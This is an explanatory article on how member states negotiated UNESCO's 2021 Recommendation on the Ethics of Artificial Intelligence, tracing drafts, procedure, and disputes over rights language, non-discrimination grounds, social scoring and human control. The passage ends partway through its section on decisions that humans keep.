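# How states negotiated UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021

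## How the draft was written and how the meeting worked

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a set of norms for governments. The General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in Paris on 23 November 2021. It sets out values and principles for AI systems over their whole life cycle, then policies for applying them in fields such as data, gender, education and health. *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (Natorski, 2024) calls the Recommendation the first global normative framework for AI and describes intense bargaining over every detail.

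Experts representing 102 of UNESCO's 193 member states negotiated online for a week in April 2021 and another in June, with working-group talks in between. They worked on a draft that independent specialists had written and UNESCO's staff had revised.

### What a UNESCO recommendation is

The General Conference sets norms mainly through conventions and recommendations. UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) requires a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention, which binds the states that ratify it, but only a simple majority to adopt a recommendation, which states do not ratify. Every member state must submit either kind of text to its competent authorities within a year of the session's close. The rules of procedure in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) also require states to report to the Conference on what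 they have done to put the text into effect.

So a government can decline to follow a recommendation without breaking a treaty, but it is supposed to submit the text to its own institutions and later report on what it has done. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a comparison of international AI instruments, correctly treats the Recommendation as a political commitment without legal force, but wrongly says that 193 countries signed it. The only signatures in the procedure are those of the Conference's president and UNESCO's Director-General, who authenticate the text. During the negotiations, the majority more than once answered a request for softer wording by pointing out that the text was not binding anyway.

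### From the mandate to the revised draft

In November 2019 the General Conference, at its 40th session, asked the Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, to prepare an instrument on the ethics of AI and bring a draft to the next session, in 2021. The resolution specified that the instrument would be a recommendation, so states did not negotiate that year over whether to have a treaty.

In March 2020, Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions to the Ad Hoc Expert Group. They elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, as chair. In *‘Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept’*, an interview with the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that observed the drafting, she said that earlier ethical guidelines for AI had all come from the Global North, with perhaps one African taking part. Her group started from values instead of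 legal norms, which in her view let it draw on more traditions. One value, at first called "living in harmony", combined the African idea of Ubuntu, that a person is a person through others, with Latin American and Asian ideas about living alongside nature.

The experts worked online because of the pandemic and produced a text in about six weeks. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) appeared in May with a notice that the group would keep revising it until September in response to a public consultation. According to the cover note to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the consultation consisted of an online survey with more than 800 responses, regional meetings with more than 500 participants, and citizens' workshops with roughly 500 more. Together they yielded over 50,000 comments from about 1,800 people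 and organisations.

The experts finished the first draft on 7 September 2020, and UNESCO sent it to governments for comment by 31 December. Forty-eight member states, a quarter of the membership, and two observers sent written comments. The Secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff, spent January and February 2021 working these into the text. UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021) records that the revised draft went out to member states in March for the meeting. This draft contained four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas.

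| Version | Date | Who produced it | Where it went next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | May 2020 | Expert group | Public consultation |
| First draft | 7 September 2020 | Expert group | Governments, for written comment |
| Revised draft | March 2021 | Secretariat | Intergovernmental meeting |
| Approved text | 25 June 2021 | Intergovernmental meeting | General Conference |
| Adopted text | 23 November 2021 | General Conference | Member states |

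Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that international AI policy invites many kinds of participants but leaves the decisions to states. The order of events here supports him. The public gave its views to the experts in the summer of 2020, and governments and the Secretariat controlled the text from September onwards.

The same order of events limits what a comparison of versions can show. Comparing the first draft with the approved text shows what changed in nine months, but not who changed it. Between those two versions, and before the meeting opened, the Secretariat revised the draft to incorporate written demands from 48 governments. A phrase in the June 2021 text that was not in the first draft may therefore come from a ministry's letter of the previous December. Attributing it to the meeting requires further evidence, and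 the best available comes from the meeting's rapporteur. The approved and adopted texts are easier to compare because there was no version between them.

### Who took part

UNESCO classed the meeting as Category II, meaning that its main participants represented their governments. These participants were technical and legal experts. Each government had one vote, but in practice the representatives worked by consensus.

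According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), about 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. Two of the observers, the Holy See and the United States, were states outside UNESCO. The United States later rejoined, but since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 it has announced that it will leave again (环球网, *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会*, 2026). Under UNESCO's Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so the country will remain a member until at least the end of 2026.

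Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired the meeting. Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia was its rapporteur, the officer who writes the record, and the four vice-chairs came from Spain, Slovenia, Mexico and Bangladesh. Geingos's report is the main evidence for what happened. Like most such reports, it names a state when that state asked for its view to be recorded, and otherwise refers mostly to "Member States" or "some Member States", so it is often easier to identify the states that lost an argument than those that won.

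### How an amendment made its way through

Most delegations opened the April session by praising the draft. They then had to deal with the number of changes they wanted to make to it. Al Mulla proposed, and all the member states accepted, four tests for deciding which amendments the meeting would discuss:

1. The amendment had to be of high importance to the country.
2. It had to concern the substance of the Recommendation.
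3. It had to leave intact the effectiveness of a non-binding instrument.
4. It could not revive a point already debated, raise one that another part of the text might cover, or deal only with language and style.

Even with this filter, the session went slowly. UNESCO afterwards circulated a working document consisting of the preamble and paragraphs 26 to 141, so the delegates had covered 25 paragraphs in five days. At least five of those (2, 13, 14, 19 and 25) stayed in brackets, the usual mark for wording not yet agreed. Two were on hold pending a list of grounds for non-discrimination.

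At that rate the text would have missed the General Conference. UNESCO's rules, in their 1996 edition, require an approved draft to reach member states seventy days before the Conference opens, which meant the end of August for a 9 November opening. The meeting therefore agreed to hold Intersessional Consultations in a working group led by Al Mulla that any member state could join. On 17 May UNESCO sent states the remaining text with the April amendments that met the four tests. States could add other amendments they thought met the tests, and on 31 May they received a single document containing everything.

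The consultations ran for more than 40 hours, on 12 days over three weeks, and covered paragraphs 26 to 134. Delegates had to deal with over 300 amendments, which left about eight minutes for each, and every country could explain the reasons for its own. Some paragraphs took many hours, according to Geingos, so many others must have gone through very quickly. She credited the progress to delegates who withdrew amendments when nobody supported them, or who did not insist.

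The working group could propose wording, but only the plenary, the full meeting, could decide on it. In June the plenary took the paragraphs one at a time and approved most of them as the working group had left them. The working group had not gone through the preamble or the last few paragraphs. Any state could ask to reopen a paragraph, and several did, but Al Mulla allowed only amendments that states had submitted in time. Iran therefore lost the chance to add a reference to the Tunis Agenda, a 2005 United Nations document on the information society. A state that failed to persuade the others, or came too late, could let the consensus stand and have its concern recorded in the rapporteur's report. Russia and Iran did this far more than any other state.

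The arrangement favoured the existing draft. An amendment needed active support to be adopted, whereas the existing wording stayed if its critics gave up, as they often did. In April, delegates bracketed paragraph 14, on harm to people and communities, and paragraph 25, on proportionality, but in June they approved both in their original form. The third test also favoured the draft, because delegates could object that softening the text would weaken an instrument that was already voluntary.

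Staffing probably mattered as well. The consultations drew 130 experts from 70 countries, while the formal meeting drew some 300 participants and 102 member states. At least 32 of the states that approved the text in June had therefore been absent from the talks that produced most of its wording. Geingos wrote that the same participants attended both, which cannot be quite right given her own figures. The absent states regularly received the results, as all member states did, and they could reopen a paragraph in plenary. But a delegation without enough staff to join 12 days of video calls in May and June was poorly placed to dispute the wording at the end.

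Because the delegates wanted consensus, a state that kept objecting could still sometimes get a small change in wording in return for its agreement. It could rarely remove text that most other states wanted to keep.

### One word in paragraph 2

Paragraph 2 of the Recommendation comes closest to defining AI, although it begins by stating that the text does not aim to define it, because a definition would have to change with the technology. The expert group's first draft described AI systems as "technological systems" that can process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour.

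In April a discussion arose over whether AI systems were technological or socio-technological. On the second view, a system includes the people and organisations around the software as well as the software itself. If a welfare office follows an algorithm's scores when it decides on claims, for example, the system includes the way the office uses the scores, not just the scoring program. Ruttkamp-Bloem's own group had written "technological", although she had made a related point to the Rathenau Instituut about trustworthiness, which she thought people in Europe too often reduced to the accuracy and robustness of the machine.

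The delegates could not settle the matter and put the paragraph in brackets. The Intersessional Consultations began at paragraph 26 and did not cover it, so it returned to the plenary in June unchanged since April. The delegates then agreed to drop the adjective, and the stated reason was to cover the broadest range of systems. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the version that the meeting approved on 25 June, uses the phrase "AI systems as systems". Geingos did not say which states had been on which side.

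Natorski attributes the overall compromise partly to what he calls "situated normative ambiguity", and the label suits this case because each side could read the text in its own way. Deleting the adjective may not have changed much, though. A few lines later, the approved text still describes AI systems as "information-processing technologies", which supports the narrower view.

The paragraph also shows how little a plain comparison of versions can prove. Geingos reported that the delegates deleted the word "technical", but the word in the first draft was "technological". Either the Secretariat had altered it in the meantime or she misremembered. Several other things in paragraph 2 changed between September 2020 and June 2021, and her report accounts for none of them:

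- The first draft listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises. The approved text has "security and policing" and "dual use", the term for technology with both civilian and military applications.
- A claim that the features under discussion command "large international consensus" has gone.
- Large technology companies, smaller firms and start-ups have become "business enterprises".

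The removal of "weaponization" looks like the kind of change a government would ask for, and one may have. The two texts don't show whether such a request came in a letter in December or from the floor in April.

### The lists in the preamble

The first draft's preamble named many other documents on AI. One paragraph listed work by intergovernmental bodies: the Council of Europe, the European Union, the OECD, the G20, the G7, the African Union and the Arab League. Another covered work by companies, professional bodies and campaigners, including that of the engineers' association IEEE and the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI. A third listed UNESCO's own declarations alongside reports by UN officials.

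In June the member states cut most of this, on the grounds that no list could be complete and any list would soon be out of date. They removed three paragraphs from the preamble. The approved text acknowledges in one sentence that UN entities, other intergovernmental organisations, the private sector and scientists have produced their own frameworks, without naming any. Later in the text, the delegates also cut a list of organisations that UNESCO would work with to promote the Recommendation, but they kept three of UNESCO's own ethics advisory bodies after asking the Secretariat for clarification.

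The states did not apply the principle everywhere. The approved preamble lists more human rights treaties than the first draft did, and the 1951 refugee convention is one of the additions. States evidently thought it safer to name treaties they had negotiated and ratified than principles from a body to which many of them do not belong.

Many delegates wanted a record of what the experts had worked from, so the meeting moved the three deleted paragraphs to an annex of the rapporteur's report. Iran wanted them removed completely because there was no consensus on their content, and it had that objection recorded. Little was at stake legally, since the annex is part of the report and not the Recommendation. But a state that had never accepted the OECD's principles, for example, had some reason to resist even a passing suggestion that UNESCO's members had built on them.

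The annex also gives a partial view of the draft after the Secretariat's revision, because it reproduces the wording of the preamble as it stood during the negotiation. Compared with the first draft, its paragraphs add the Global Partnership on AI and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments, and leave out a set called the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. The annex also shows why the paragraph numbers Geingos cited don't match the approved text. She used the numbering of the draft under negotiation, and three of its preamble paragraphs were then removed and a new one added.

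### Adoption in November 2021

The text went to the General Conference as UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 14 September. The Conference could amend it and adopt it by a simple majority. Angshuman Kaushik wrote in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* that all 193 member states adopted it unanimously on 24 November. That date is a day late, since the operative clause of the published edition, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives 23 November. The error is a reason to treat the word "unanimously" with some care too, though Azoulay's remarks on 25 November also suggest that the adoption was unanimous. She told journalists that many had thought it "extremely hard if not impossible" to find common ground among 193 states, as Global Issues reported in *UNESCO Member States Adopt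 Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021).

Even if states adopted the Recommendation unanimously in November, some may still have held the reservations they expressed in June. Whether any state repeated them from the floor would have to be checked in the Conference's proceedings, because the published edition contains only the text of the Recommendation.

The wording changes between June and November are editorial from the preamble through paragraph 9. The November text fills in the dates of the session, varies the openings of a run of paragraphs that all began with "Recognizing", corrects the reference number of a UN resolution and tidies the grammar of a clause on international law. In paragraph 4, it also removes the capital letters from "Ethical Impact Assessment", a structured review of an AI system's effects on people and their surroundings. Russia had asked for the same change to a different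 paragraph in June, but the request was only recorded. The November change may have been partly a response to Russia's request, or it may just have been copy-editing.

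## Human rights, equality and the relation of ethics to law

### The grounds for non-discrimination

When the April session ended, paragraph 13, on human dignity, and paragraph 19, on diversity, were still in brackets because the delegates could not agree on a list that appears in both. It names characteristics, such as religion or disability, that should make no difference to a person's worth or chance of taking part. Paragraph 28, on fairness, has the same list.

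In May 2020, the expert group wrote in UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) that dignity does not depend on "gender and sexual orientation", among other things. UNESCO's first draft had "sexual orientation and gender identity" in all three paragraphs, but the phrase was gone from them in the text that the UNESCO meeting approved in June 2021.

| Where it appears | Grounds |
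|---|---|
| Both texts | Gender, age, language, religion, political opinion, national, ethnic and social origin, birth, disability |
| First draft only | Sex, other opinion, indigenous origin, sexual orientation, gender identity, property |
| Approved text only | Race, colour, descent |
| Closing words | "Other status" in the first draft, "any other grounds" in the approved text |

The list also gained race and colour. The experts had not mentioned either, which is strange given how much of the worry about biased algorithms is about race.

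In April a working group drew up a list, but the plenary rejected it. The problem came up again in the Intersessional Consultations, in paragraph 28. According to Geingos's report for UNESCO, states agreed there to return to the rejected list. They approved it for paragraph 28 and for paragraph 74, on sensitive data, and in June the plenary adopted it for paragraphs 13 and 19. Geingos does not explain why states accepted a list they had turned down weeks earlier. The order of work probably helped, because once the list was in two paragraphs, a state that wanted a different one in paragraph 13 would have had to argue for an inconsistent text.

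She also doesn't name a state on either side. It is unclear whether the delegates or the Secretariat removed the phrase. Russia is an obvious candidate because it objected to "gender diversity" elsewhere, but there is no evidence that it asked for this change. The agreed list also doesn't seem to favour one side. It dropped "sex" and kept "gender", while governments that dislike talk of gender identity usually prefer to keep "sex" and drop "gender".

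The first draft named sexual orientation, but the approved text does not. If an employer's hiring software guessed applicants' sexual orientation from their browsing and marked some of them down, a critic would now have to argue that sexual orientation falls under "any other grounds". A government that disagreed could cite this change between the drafts.

The list of grounds fits paragraph 74 badly. That paragraph gives examples of data whose disclosure could cause "exceptional damage, injury or hardship". The first draft's examples included trade union membership and sexual life, but the approved text uses the list of grounds instead, ending with "any other characteristics". Age and language now count as sensitive data, while trade union membership can be covered only by the closing words. The negotiators probably reused the list because they had managed to agree on it.

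### Russia and "gender diversity"

States discussed gender at length in the Intersessional Consultations and decided to keep the emphasis on women and girls. Their reasons were that women and girls face particular difficulties in AI and that gender is one of UNESCO's two global priorities.

In June Russia asked the plenary to reopen paragraph 92, which calls on states to promote "gender diversity" in AI research. It proposed changing the phrase to "gender equality" or adding boys and men. Geingos reported to UNESCO that the other states kept to the existing wording, and noted Russia's concern that not all countries recognise gender diversity as a concept.

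In context the phrase is fairly mild. Paragraph 92 proposes incentives for girls and women to enter the field, action against stereotyping and harassment, and the sharing of good practice. The experts had written the same thing in the education chapter of the first draft, and the paragraph later moved to the gender chapter. Russia was presumably less worried about these measures than about a term that could cover more than two genders. The text uses Russia's alternative, "gender equality", in several other places, but the majority was defending the existing wording and did not need to compromise.

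The approved chapter still includes the term "gender diversity" but no longer contains the more explicit "gender identities". The first draft that UNESCO circulated referred to avoiding violence against girls and women "and all other types of gender identities". The corresponding paragraph of the approved text, number 90, has "under-represented groups" instead. Geingos does not mention this change, which may also have been made before the meeting.

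### Human rights and local custom in paragraph 65

Paragraph 65 asks states to make sure that the people and companies behind AI systems act in line with international human rights law. In the first draft, UNESCO's experts added that states should do so with "awareness and respect" for cultural and social diversity, "including local customs and religious traditions". They did not say how to resolve a conflict between a custom and a right.

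The paragraph that came to the plenary in June ended "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Iran and Russia asked to delete the reference to precedence, and Russia also wanted to delete the mention of local customs and religious traditions.

Iran's request would have required states to consider both human rights and religious tradition, without ranking one above the other. Russia's would have removed the ranking and the most concrete examples of what human rights were supposed to outrank. The other states considered the paragraph a delicate compromise between different points of view, according to Geingos's report for UNESCO, and both phrases stayed.

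She calls the wording they kept the "original text". She must mean the text in front of the plenary, since the first draft had no precedence clause. Either the Secretariat or the states added the clause between that draft and the plenary.

The approved text ranks human rights above custom less firmly than the word "precedence" suggests. It combines "due regard" to the precedence of human rights with "full consideration" of customs and traditions, and lawyers could dispute which phrase is stronger. Still, if a bank's lending software required a husband's consent before approving his wife's loan, and the bank cited local custom, the wife would have the stronger case under paragraph 65.

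### Whether ethics may fill the gaps in law

The preamble raised a similar question about whether human rights, if they take precedence over custom, also take precedence over the ethical values that the Recommendation sets out. The answer changed from version to version across the text UNESCO published in May 2020 and the two later ones.

| | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
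| What ethical values do for legal norms | "Powerfully shape" their development | "Powerfully shape" their development | "Help develop and implement" them |
| When they offer guidance | Where norms are unclear or missing | Where norms are unclear or missing | In view of the fast pace of technology |
| What global ethical standards are for | "Harmonizing AI-related legal norms" | "Harmonizing AI-related legal norms" | "Developing AI-related norms" |
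| How they relate to international law | States apply the law if that fits ethical frameworks | Standards and law work side by side | Standards fully respect the law |

The May version went furthest. Under it, states would apply international law responsibly, but only "in line with ethical frameworks" and where doing so caused no local harm. Read literally, this would have let a government set aside a treaty on ethical grounds. The experts themselves dropped the condition by September, after the public consultation. In its response to that consultation, Global Partners Digital, which works for human rights in technology policy, had asked for human rights to run through the whole text and for the removal of subjective terms with no clear international definition, such as "fairness" (GPD, 2020).

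The September version still let ethics guide governments where the reach of a legal norm was unclear or no norm yet existed. Some states objected because they wanted ethical values to supplement existing law without replacing or shaping it, and they feared that readers would conclude that human rights were no longer fit for purpose. Many others replied that the proposed amendments completely changed the paragraph's meaning. The expert group's chair explained that nobody intended to replace law, and that ethical reflection could help people understand the issues. Geingos reported to UNESCO that members still insisted on treating human rights law as the most important source, with ethics as guidance in a fast-moving field.

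The experts had a reasonable case. There may be no statute that settles whether a company should offer a chatbot that imitates a dead relative, and someone has to decide on some basis before parliament legislates. The problem was allowing ethics to guide decisions wherever the law was unclear. Human rights treaties use general terms, and how they apply to a new technology is nearly always unclear at first. A government could have called the law on face recognition unclear and then relied on ethical values of its own choosing.

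Geingos describes the drafting of the final paragraph as "rather soft", and the approved preamble indeed never states outright that human rights law ranks above ethics, though smaller changes imply it. The first draft based a normative framework for AI "in ethics, as well as human rights", with law further down. The approved text puts legal frameworks first, human rights second and ethics third. Paragraph 11, on conflicts between principles, originally described trade-offs that human rights law would guide. It now requires any limit on a right to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

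Paragraph 10 of the text UNESCO's meeting approved still gives values a powerful role "in shaping policy measures and legal norms", although some states had not wanted ethics to shape law at all. The delegates had dealt with this paragraph in April and do not seem to have gone back to it after they reached the preamble two months later.

Some states objected to the word "harmonizing" in the next paragraph of the preamble. Harmonising legal norms means bringing national laws into line with one another, and these states pointed out that nobody had an international mandate to do this for AI. They added that variety might be useful because it leaves room for improvement. A few also wanted ethical standards to be "on the basis of" international law. The compromise gave ethical standards a key part in "developing AI-related norms", provided that they fully respect international law. It also dropped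 the word "legal", so the norms could be either voluntary codes or statutes.

Russia still had its reservation noted. It considered it premature to talk of harmonising or developing norms when states had yet to adopt international ethical standards. But the Recommendation was an attempt to set such standards, so the objection would have applied to almost any statement of the standards' purpose. At the General Conference in November, Russia, China and others proposed further technical amendments. According to *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a summary by Japan's communications ministry (総務省), many countries welcomed the text and its substance did not change.

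### Global Partners Digital's two verdicts

The states that worried about ethics displacing law had support from outside the meeting. On 30 April, the last day of the first session, GPD's *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) called the choice of an ethical approach disappointing.

GPD argued that human rights law already covers most of the harm AI can do to people, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and that the UN's guiding principles on business already set out what companies should do about it. Governments around the world recognise that law, though they apply it differently, and no ethical framework was likely to gain the same standing. In GPD's view, writing a separate framework therefore suggested that human rights law was inadequate, and it also gave governments that wanted to avoid their obligations a weaker standard to cite. GPD accepted that many people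 turn to ethics in good faith.

It wanted the Recommendation to build on human rights law, not to supplement it or offer an alternative. It also objected that the revised draft never properly defined "ethics" or "ethical values", and that "quality of life" and "just" societies were equally vague. It thought that, because the draft listed around 100 policy recommendations in no order of priority, the important ones on impact assessment and oversight got lost among advice on museums and digital training for artists.

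By August, GPD was happier with the text. *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), GPD's assessment of the final version, found it more clearly grounded in human rights law, with more references to states' obligations under that law. The text now mostly treated ethics as a supplement to human rights rather than a replacement for them. However, it still contained the undefined terms, and only "quality of life" came with a proviso that it could not be used to justify violating human rights.

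GPD had relaxed its standard a little, since in April it had not wanted ethics as a supplement either. But the changes in the preamble support its view of the direction the text was taking. The meeting was only partly responsible for the improvement, because the experts had already removed the worst sentence of the May 2020 text, and GPD had found the revised draft better than the consultation text before the delegates finished their first week.

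### What states would call a right

Although states gave human rights law first place, some asked during the Intersessional Consultations to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, rather than add new ones. The compromise, as Geingos described it to UNESCO, kept the word "right" for privacy but removed it from access to information and from notice of algorithmic decisions.

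The first draft gave people "the right to be aware" when a decision was based on an algorithm, but the approved text says they "should be fully informed". Paragraph 51 had linked its transparency rules to "the right of access to information". Negotiators deleted "right of", which left the awkward phrase "the access to information". In June the plenary made a similar change in the preamble, replacing "barriers of rights to information" with "barriers to access to information".

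Access to information could fairly be called a right, because Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information. The Declaration dates from 1948 and does not cover notice of algorithmic decisions, which was a new idea.

The first draft said people had a right to know when a decision was based on an algorithm, and that they could ask for an explanation. The version that UNESCO's meeting approved also covers decisions that an algorithm merely informs. It adds that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. But it drops the word "right", so these protections are things governments and companies should provide rather than entitlements people can claim.

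The heading on privacy, however, came to mention a right, changing from "Privacy" in the first draft to "Right to Privacy, and Data Protection" in the approved text. But the wording on erasing personal data became weaker, with an "ability" to erase it, subject to exceptions, replacing a "right to erasure".

The United Kingdom and Singapore accepted paragraph 32, on privacy, but asked Geingos to record that they would have preferred the wording of the Universal Declaration, which protects people from "arbitrary interference with his privacy, family, home or correspondence". A ban on arbitrary interference implies that some interference is acceptable, for example when the police intercept messages under a warrant. Paragraph 32 has no such qualifier and calls privacy a right that others must respect, protect and promote throughout the life cycle of an AI system. Geingos does not give the two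 governments' reasons, but their wording would have left more room for surveillance with a legal basis. Paragraph 72 restores some of that room by asking states to protect privacy "in accordance with international law".

### Ubuntu in paragraph 23

GPD feared that the Recommendation would give too much room to ideas from outside human rights law. The Dutch researcher Dorine van Norren, who had coordinated her country's UNESCO affairs until 2020, worried about the opposite. She argued in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (2022) that the preparatory study by UNESCO's ethics commission started from supposedly universal ideas of individual rights, and that these do not fully fit a philosophy built on relations between people. That philosophy entered the negotiated text in paragraph 23.

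Paragraph 23 describes every human as part of a "greater whole", and the United Kingdom asked where this idea came from. Geingos answered in a report for UNESCO that it came from Ubuntu, and cited three scholars. One of them, J. S. Mbiti, wrote "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am". Another, M. B. Ramose, wrote that neither the individual nor the community can pursue its purposes without recognising how closely they are bound to each other. Ruttkamp-Bloem had earlier credited Latin American and Asian ideas as well, but the report mentions only the African source. Paragraph 23 itself doesn't name a source.

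The value this paragraph belongs to was called "living in harmony" in May 2020 and "living in harmony and peace" in the first draft, and is now called "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The new name, or at least part of it, probably predates the meeting, because GPD had already complained in April about a call for AI to ensure "just" societies.

The value's content changed along with its name. In the first draft, solidarity meant a search for peaceful relations, "tending towards consensus with others and harmony with the natural environment". The approved text refers to "care for others" and does not mention consensus or harmony. It adds that the value must be consistent with human rights, and that AI should not undermine "freedom and autonomous decision-making".

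The removal of consensus from the paragraph is significant for readers who know Ubuntu. Van Norren (2020), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu*, describes it as an ethic that starts from the community, prefers consensus to representative democracy, and values openness within the group above individual privacy. The paragraph keeps the idea that people depend on one another but drops the part of Ubuntu most likely to conflict with the individual rights that states were strengthening elsewhere in the text.

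### Minority languages

Most of Russia's objections were meant to narrow the text, but in paragraph 106 it wanted a longer list of languages. The paragraph concerns online courses and other materials for teaching AI ethics, which under the first draft would be "in local languages". During the Intersessional Consultations, states discussed whether to mention indigenous and minority languages too. They settled on "local languages, including indigenous languages" because they thought "local" already covered minority languages.

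Russia asked UNESCO's rapporteur to record its concern that the omission could exclude language minorities from AI ethics education. The majority's reasoning was not very consistent, since "local" also covers most indigenous languages, which the delegates named anyway. The preceding paragraph of the text approved at the meeting asks states to promote minorities' participation in AI education, but it does not require teaching materials in their languages.

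## Social scoring, mass surveillance, human control and disclosure

### Where the sentence in paragraph 26 came from

Most of the Recommendation is about how to use AI well, but paragraph 26 of the text that UNESCO's meeting approved ends, "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring usually means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse according to the score. Mass surveillance means watching whole populations instead of particular suspects.

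The sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance is in neither of the expert group's drafts and was probably added between late April and June 2021. When GPD assessed the revised draft on 30 April, it quoted another sentence of paragraph 26, on life and death decisions, whose wording had not changed since the first draft, but it did not mention social scoring. In August, GPD listed the reference to social scoring and mass surveillance among the improvements in the final text and called it "additional language". GPD could have overlooked the sentence in April, but that is unlikely for a human rights group looking for such provisions.

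The change most likely happened during the Intersessional Consultations, which began at paragraph 26. Geingos's report for UNESCO mentions neither a proposer nor a debate. It also records no concern from any state about the sentence, although it notes objections from Russia and Iran on much smaller points.

A European government may have proposed this sentence, but neither of the two sources that point that way links Germany or any other state to it. GPD observed that the new wording matched EU efforts to ban AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 18. Sitzung* (2022) reports that officials of the German UNESCO Commission told a parliamentary committee that Germany had taken a very active and successful part in the negotiations, but they were speaking about the negotiations as a whole.

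### How strong the wording is

The negotiators used "should" here, although the text has stronger verbs nearby. Earlier in the same paragraph, it says the use of an AI method "must not violate or abuse human rights", and paragraph 25 uses "shall".

The states also left "social scoring" and "mass surveillance" undefined. A bank's credit score rates people on their behaviour and affects what they can borrow, yet few people would call it social scoring. If the bank also counted a customer's friends or political posts, it would be less clear whether the term applied. The text also doesn't specify how many people a camera network has to cover before it counts as mass surveillance.

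The word "purposes" probably leaves the biggest gap. A city that installs face-recognition cameras to find missing children can argue that this is their purpose, even if the cameras also record where everybody else goes. A test based on the system's effects would have been harder to avoid.

The sentence is strict, though, in that it has no exception for national security or policing. The negotiators did write exceptions into other provisions, such as the one on erasing personal data. A government that admitted to mass surveillance could not defend it under paragraph 26 by citing terrorism, and would have to rely on paragraph 11, which allows limits on rights if they are lawful, necessary and proportionate.

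The sentence is also oddly placed. It begins with "In particular" but follows a sentence about leaving final decisions to humans, which could imply that the problem with social scoring is that no official approved the score. It would make more sense after the clause on human rights, where Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* put it when quoting the adopted text in November. Someone may have added it to the end of a finished paragraph.

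Paragraph 57 is less well known but in some ways goes further. It asks public authorities to assess their own AI systems and to "prohibit" the use of any that would violate the state's human rights obligations, though leaving that judgment to the state is a weakness. UNESCO's first draft asked for the assessment but did not say what should follow a bad result.

### "Ban", and the states that agreed to it

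A heading in UNESCO's announcement of the adoption began "Banning social scoring". UN News' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) reported that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" social scoring and mass surveillance, and the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* used the same verb. The Post article quoted Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO assistant director-general responsible for the text, who called such technologies invasive and said they infringe on human rights, without naming a country or company.

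Paragraph 26 says "should", and states apply the Recommendation voluntarily, so "ban" is too strong a word. Even GPD's reading, that the Recommendation calls for these systems to be prohibited, goes a little too far, because the paragraph does not ask governments to legislate against them. Biometric Update's *AI ethics keeps getting more complex and surprising* came closer by describing the text as meant, among other things, to convince countries to ban these uses.

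Global Issues quickly pointed out that the states agreeing to the sentence included countries known for using AI to watch minorities and dissidents. UNESCO officials did not name these countries, but acknowledged that there had been "difficult conversations".

Much of the coverage was about China. The South China Morning Post cited the research firm Comparitech's finding that 16 of the 20 most heavily surveilled cities were Chinese. It also noted that China had introduced its own ethical guidelines for AI just over a month earlier. Trivium China's newsletter item *Isn’t it AIronic* (2021) described English-language media as scoffing at China's decision to sign on.

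This contrast between text and practice does not show what China argued in the negotiations. Geingos does not name China in connection with this or any other dispute. The other evidence is second-hand and concerns the General Conference in November. Lutz Möller of the German UNESCO Commission told the Bundestag committee that China had tried by every means to prevent the Recommendation at the last minute. His colleague Jeannine Hausmann said that China and Russia had both agreed to it, and that some states, which she did not name, had tried to soften its human rights core. Japan's communications ministry gave a milder account, which referred to technical amendments. Möller's account and the ministry's could both be true, since a delegation can use technical amendments to delay a text. Neither mentions social scoring or surveillance, so neither shows that China opposed paragraph 26.

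Critics can still quote the sentence to a government that accepted it, but how useful that is depends on whether governments act on the text. *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (The Star, 2025) reports that in June 2025 analysts still saw a long way to go before the text became a universal, actionable framework.

### Decisions that humans should keep

All versions include the principle that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility. They differ mainly in which decisions a human has to take. The table compares UNESCO's May 2020 version with the two later ones.

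| | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions needing final human determination (paragraph 26) | None named | Life and death | Life and death, and anything irreversible or difficult to reverse |
| Relying on AI for efficacy (paragraph 36) | Humans "would have to share control" | Humans "would have to rely on" AI | Humans "would choose to rely on" AI |
| Ceding life and death decisions to AI (paragraph 36) | No rule | No rule | Not "as a rule" |
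| Diagnosis and treatment (paragraph 123) | No rule | Humans take the final decision | Humans "always" take the final decision |

In April, GPD called the life and death rule very narrow. It wanted humans to have the final say whenever an AI decision would seriously affect someone's rights, such as in the sentencing of a convicted offender. GPD was quoting the revised draft, so the extension to irreversible decisions must have come after that draft.

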